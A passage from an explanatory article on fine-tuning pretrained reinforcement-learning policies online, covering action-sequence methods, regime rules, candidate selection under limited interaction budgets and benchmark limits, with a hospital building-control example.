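where V^k(s) is a baseline value for sequences of that length. Suppose a single action has a value of 0.52 against a baseline of 0.50, and a ten-action sequence has a value of 0.48 against a baseline of 0.42. With γ at 0.99, the scores are about 0.02 and 0.07, so the longer sequence looks better despite its lower raw value. AQC then adjusts the scores for differences in spread between lengths and picks the highest.

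The table shows success rates in percent before and after a million online steps. Each figure is an average over five tasks, with four runs per task. QC is an earlier method that chooses action sequences of a fixed length, and FQL chooses single actions.

| Number of cubes | AQC | QC | FQL | RLPD (no pretraining) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 90 → 100 | 66 → 98 | 32 → 76 | 99 |
| Three | 13 → 90 | 5 → 64 | 2 → 18 | 41 |
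| Four | 9 → 88 | 3 → 73 | 0 → 3 | 0 |

With four cubes, AQC's pretrained policy succeeds 9 percent of the time, so it can lose at most 9 points, and finding success at all matters more than avoiding that loss. Action sequences seem to matter more here than pretraining alone, since FQL also has an offline phase but ends at 3 percent.

These results are strong evidence that fine-tuning can master long tasks, but they provide much less evidence about whether it protects a working policy. With two cubes, AQC starts at 90 percent and could fall a long way during fine-tuning, but a temporary drop wouldn't show up in scores from before and after. Gireesh and colleagues also keep the old data in the training batches throughout, so their results don't show what would happen without it.

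### Finding out how good the policy is

Applying the three-regime rule requires knowing the pretrained policy's return before fine-tuning begins. The dataset's average return can be computed from the log, but the policy's return must be measured by running the policy or estimated.

The critic's own estimates are a poor substitute. In the paper that proposed the rule, comparing the critic's values with the recorded returns instead gave predictions that matched only 32 of the 63 results and were the opposite of 19. Estimates of a policy's value from logged data can also be wrong, because the data may not cover the states the policy would reach.

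A warmup with the policy frozen can measure the policy's performance, but it may be too short to do so precisely. If the hospital's daily scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over the three and a half days of a WSRL warmup would have a standard error of about 5 points, as large as the margin between regimes. Reducing that error to 2 points would take 25 days. The engineers would also have to compare those days with recorded days of similar weather.

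Even an accurate average return can lead to the wrong choice because, as the researchers acknowledge, returns don't measure how much of a task the data cover. If the policy earns a higher return than the logs in April, the rule favors protecting the policy, and an engineer might discard the only recordings of frosty nights.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, argue more generally that engineers should diagnose each deployment instead of looking for the best method on a benchmark. They separately tested starting from pretrained weights, keeping Cal-QL's penalty and keeping the old data. Each helped on one task and hurt on another. They also argue that the right choice can change during training, as the agent moves beyond what its earlier knowledge covers. Two of them also worked on the three regimes, so this support is not fully independent.

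### Spending a limited interaction budget

When there are several pretrained policies to choose from, steps used to evaluate them can't be used to improve them. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) studies this trade-off with 16 candidates per dataset, trained using four algorithms with two batch sizes and two learning rates each. A round of fine-tuning uses 4,000 steps to train one candidate and 1,000 to evaluate it.

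After giving each candidate one round, the method fits a straight line to its recent scores and forecasts its future score v̂ᵢ, with an uncertainty sᵢ. If v* is the best score so far, the next round goes to the candidate with the smallest value of

$$\frac{v^* - \hat v_i}{s_i}.$$

Suppose the best score so far is 80. One candidate has a forecast of 70 with an uncertainty of 5, and another has a forecast of 50 with an uncertainty of 20. Dividing each candidate's gap to 80 by its uncertainty gives ratios of 2 and 1.5. The next round goes to the second candidate because it is more likely to exceed 80, despite its lower forecast.

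The tests used 23 datasets, with four runs each and a budget of a million steps. A score of 100 is the best any candidate could have reached, judged in hindsight.

| Strategy | Average score, 1M steps | Average score, 750K steps |
|---|---|---|
| Use the best pretrained policy without fine-tuning | 29 | 29 |
| Fine-tune one candidate picked at random | 64 | 63 |
| Fine-tune all candidates equally | 63 | 61 |
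| Choose a candidate for each round | 82 | 77 |

Choosing a candidate for each round helped most on running robots, where many candidates took a long time to improve. It worked less well on Swimmer and Ant, where scores averaged 65 and 54. Candidates there often showed no early sign of progress, so the method could use up its whole budget looking for one that improved.

The objective is a poor fit for the hospital because it counts only the best policy found. Trying each of 16 candidates for one round would take eight weeks, and even the bad ones would control the building during their rounds. In the simulated mazes, the pretrained policies did worse on average than random actions. The hospital would need to screen the candidates in a simulation first, and perhaps limit the choice to two or three.

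### How far the benchmarks reach

Most of these comparisons use the same few simulated benchmarks, so a method or rule may work better on those tasks than on others. The three-regime test covers many settings, but all come from four D4RL domains.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) finds that the settings chosen in tuning can also change the conclusion of a comparison between methods, and that different selections of benchmark tasks can produce conflicting rankings. It studies offline learning and imitation, without an online phase. Online fine-tuning adds more settings to choose, so rankings of fine-tuning methods are probably at least as sensitive to these choices.

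Gireesh and colleagues also tuned AQC in the environments where they tested it, which a hospital can't do. They tried six values of one setting and three maximum sequence lengths, and reported the best configuration for each environment. Comparisons that use fixed or published settings, such as the three-regime test and the expert-policy comparison by Wang and colleagues, are a better guide to the results an operator would get without tuning, though they may understate how well methods that need tuning can perform.

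Averages can hide the worst runs. If 14 of 15 runs drop by 2 points and one drops by 60, the average drop is only about 6. Averaging the learning curves first can make a collapse look even milder. Suppose one run scores 60, 20 and 60 at three evaluations, and another scores 60, 60 and 20. Each run lost 40 points, but their average curve is 60, 40 and 40, a drop of only 20. With only four runs per task, a rare collapse may not appear. The hospital has one building and one learning period, so its staff need to know how bad a single run can get.
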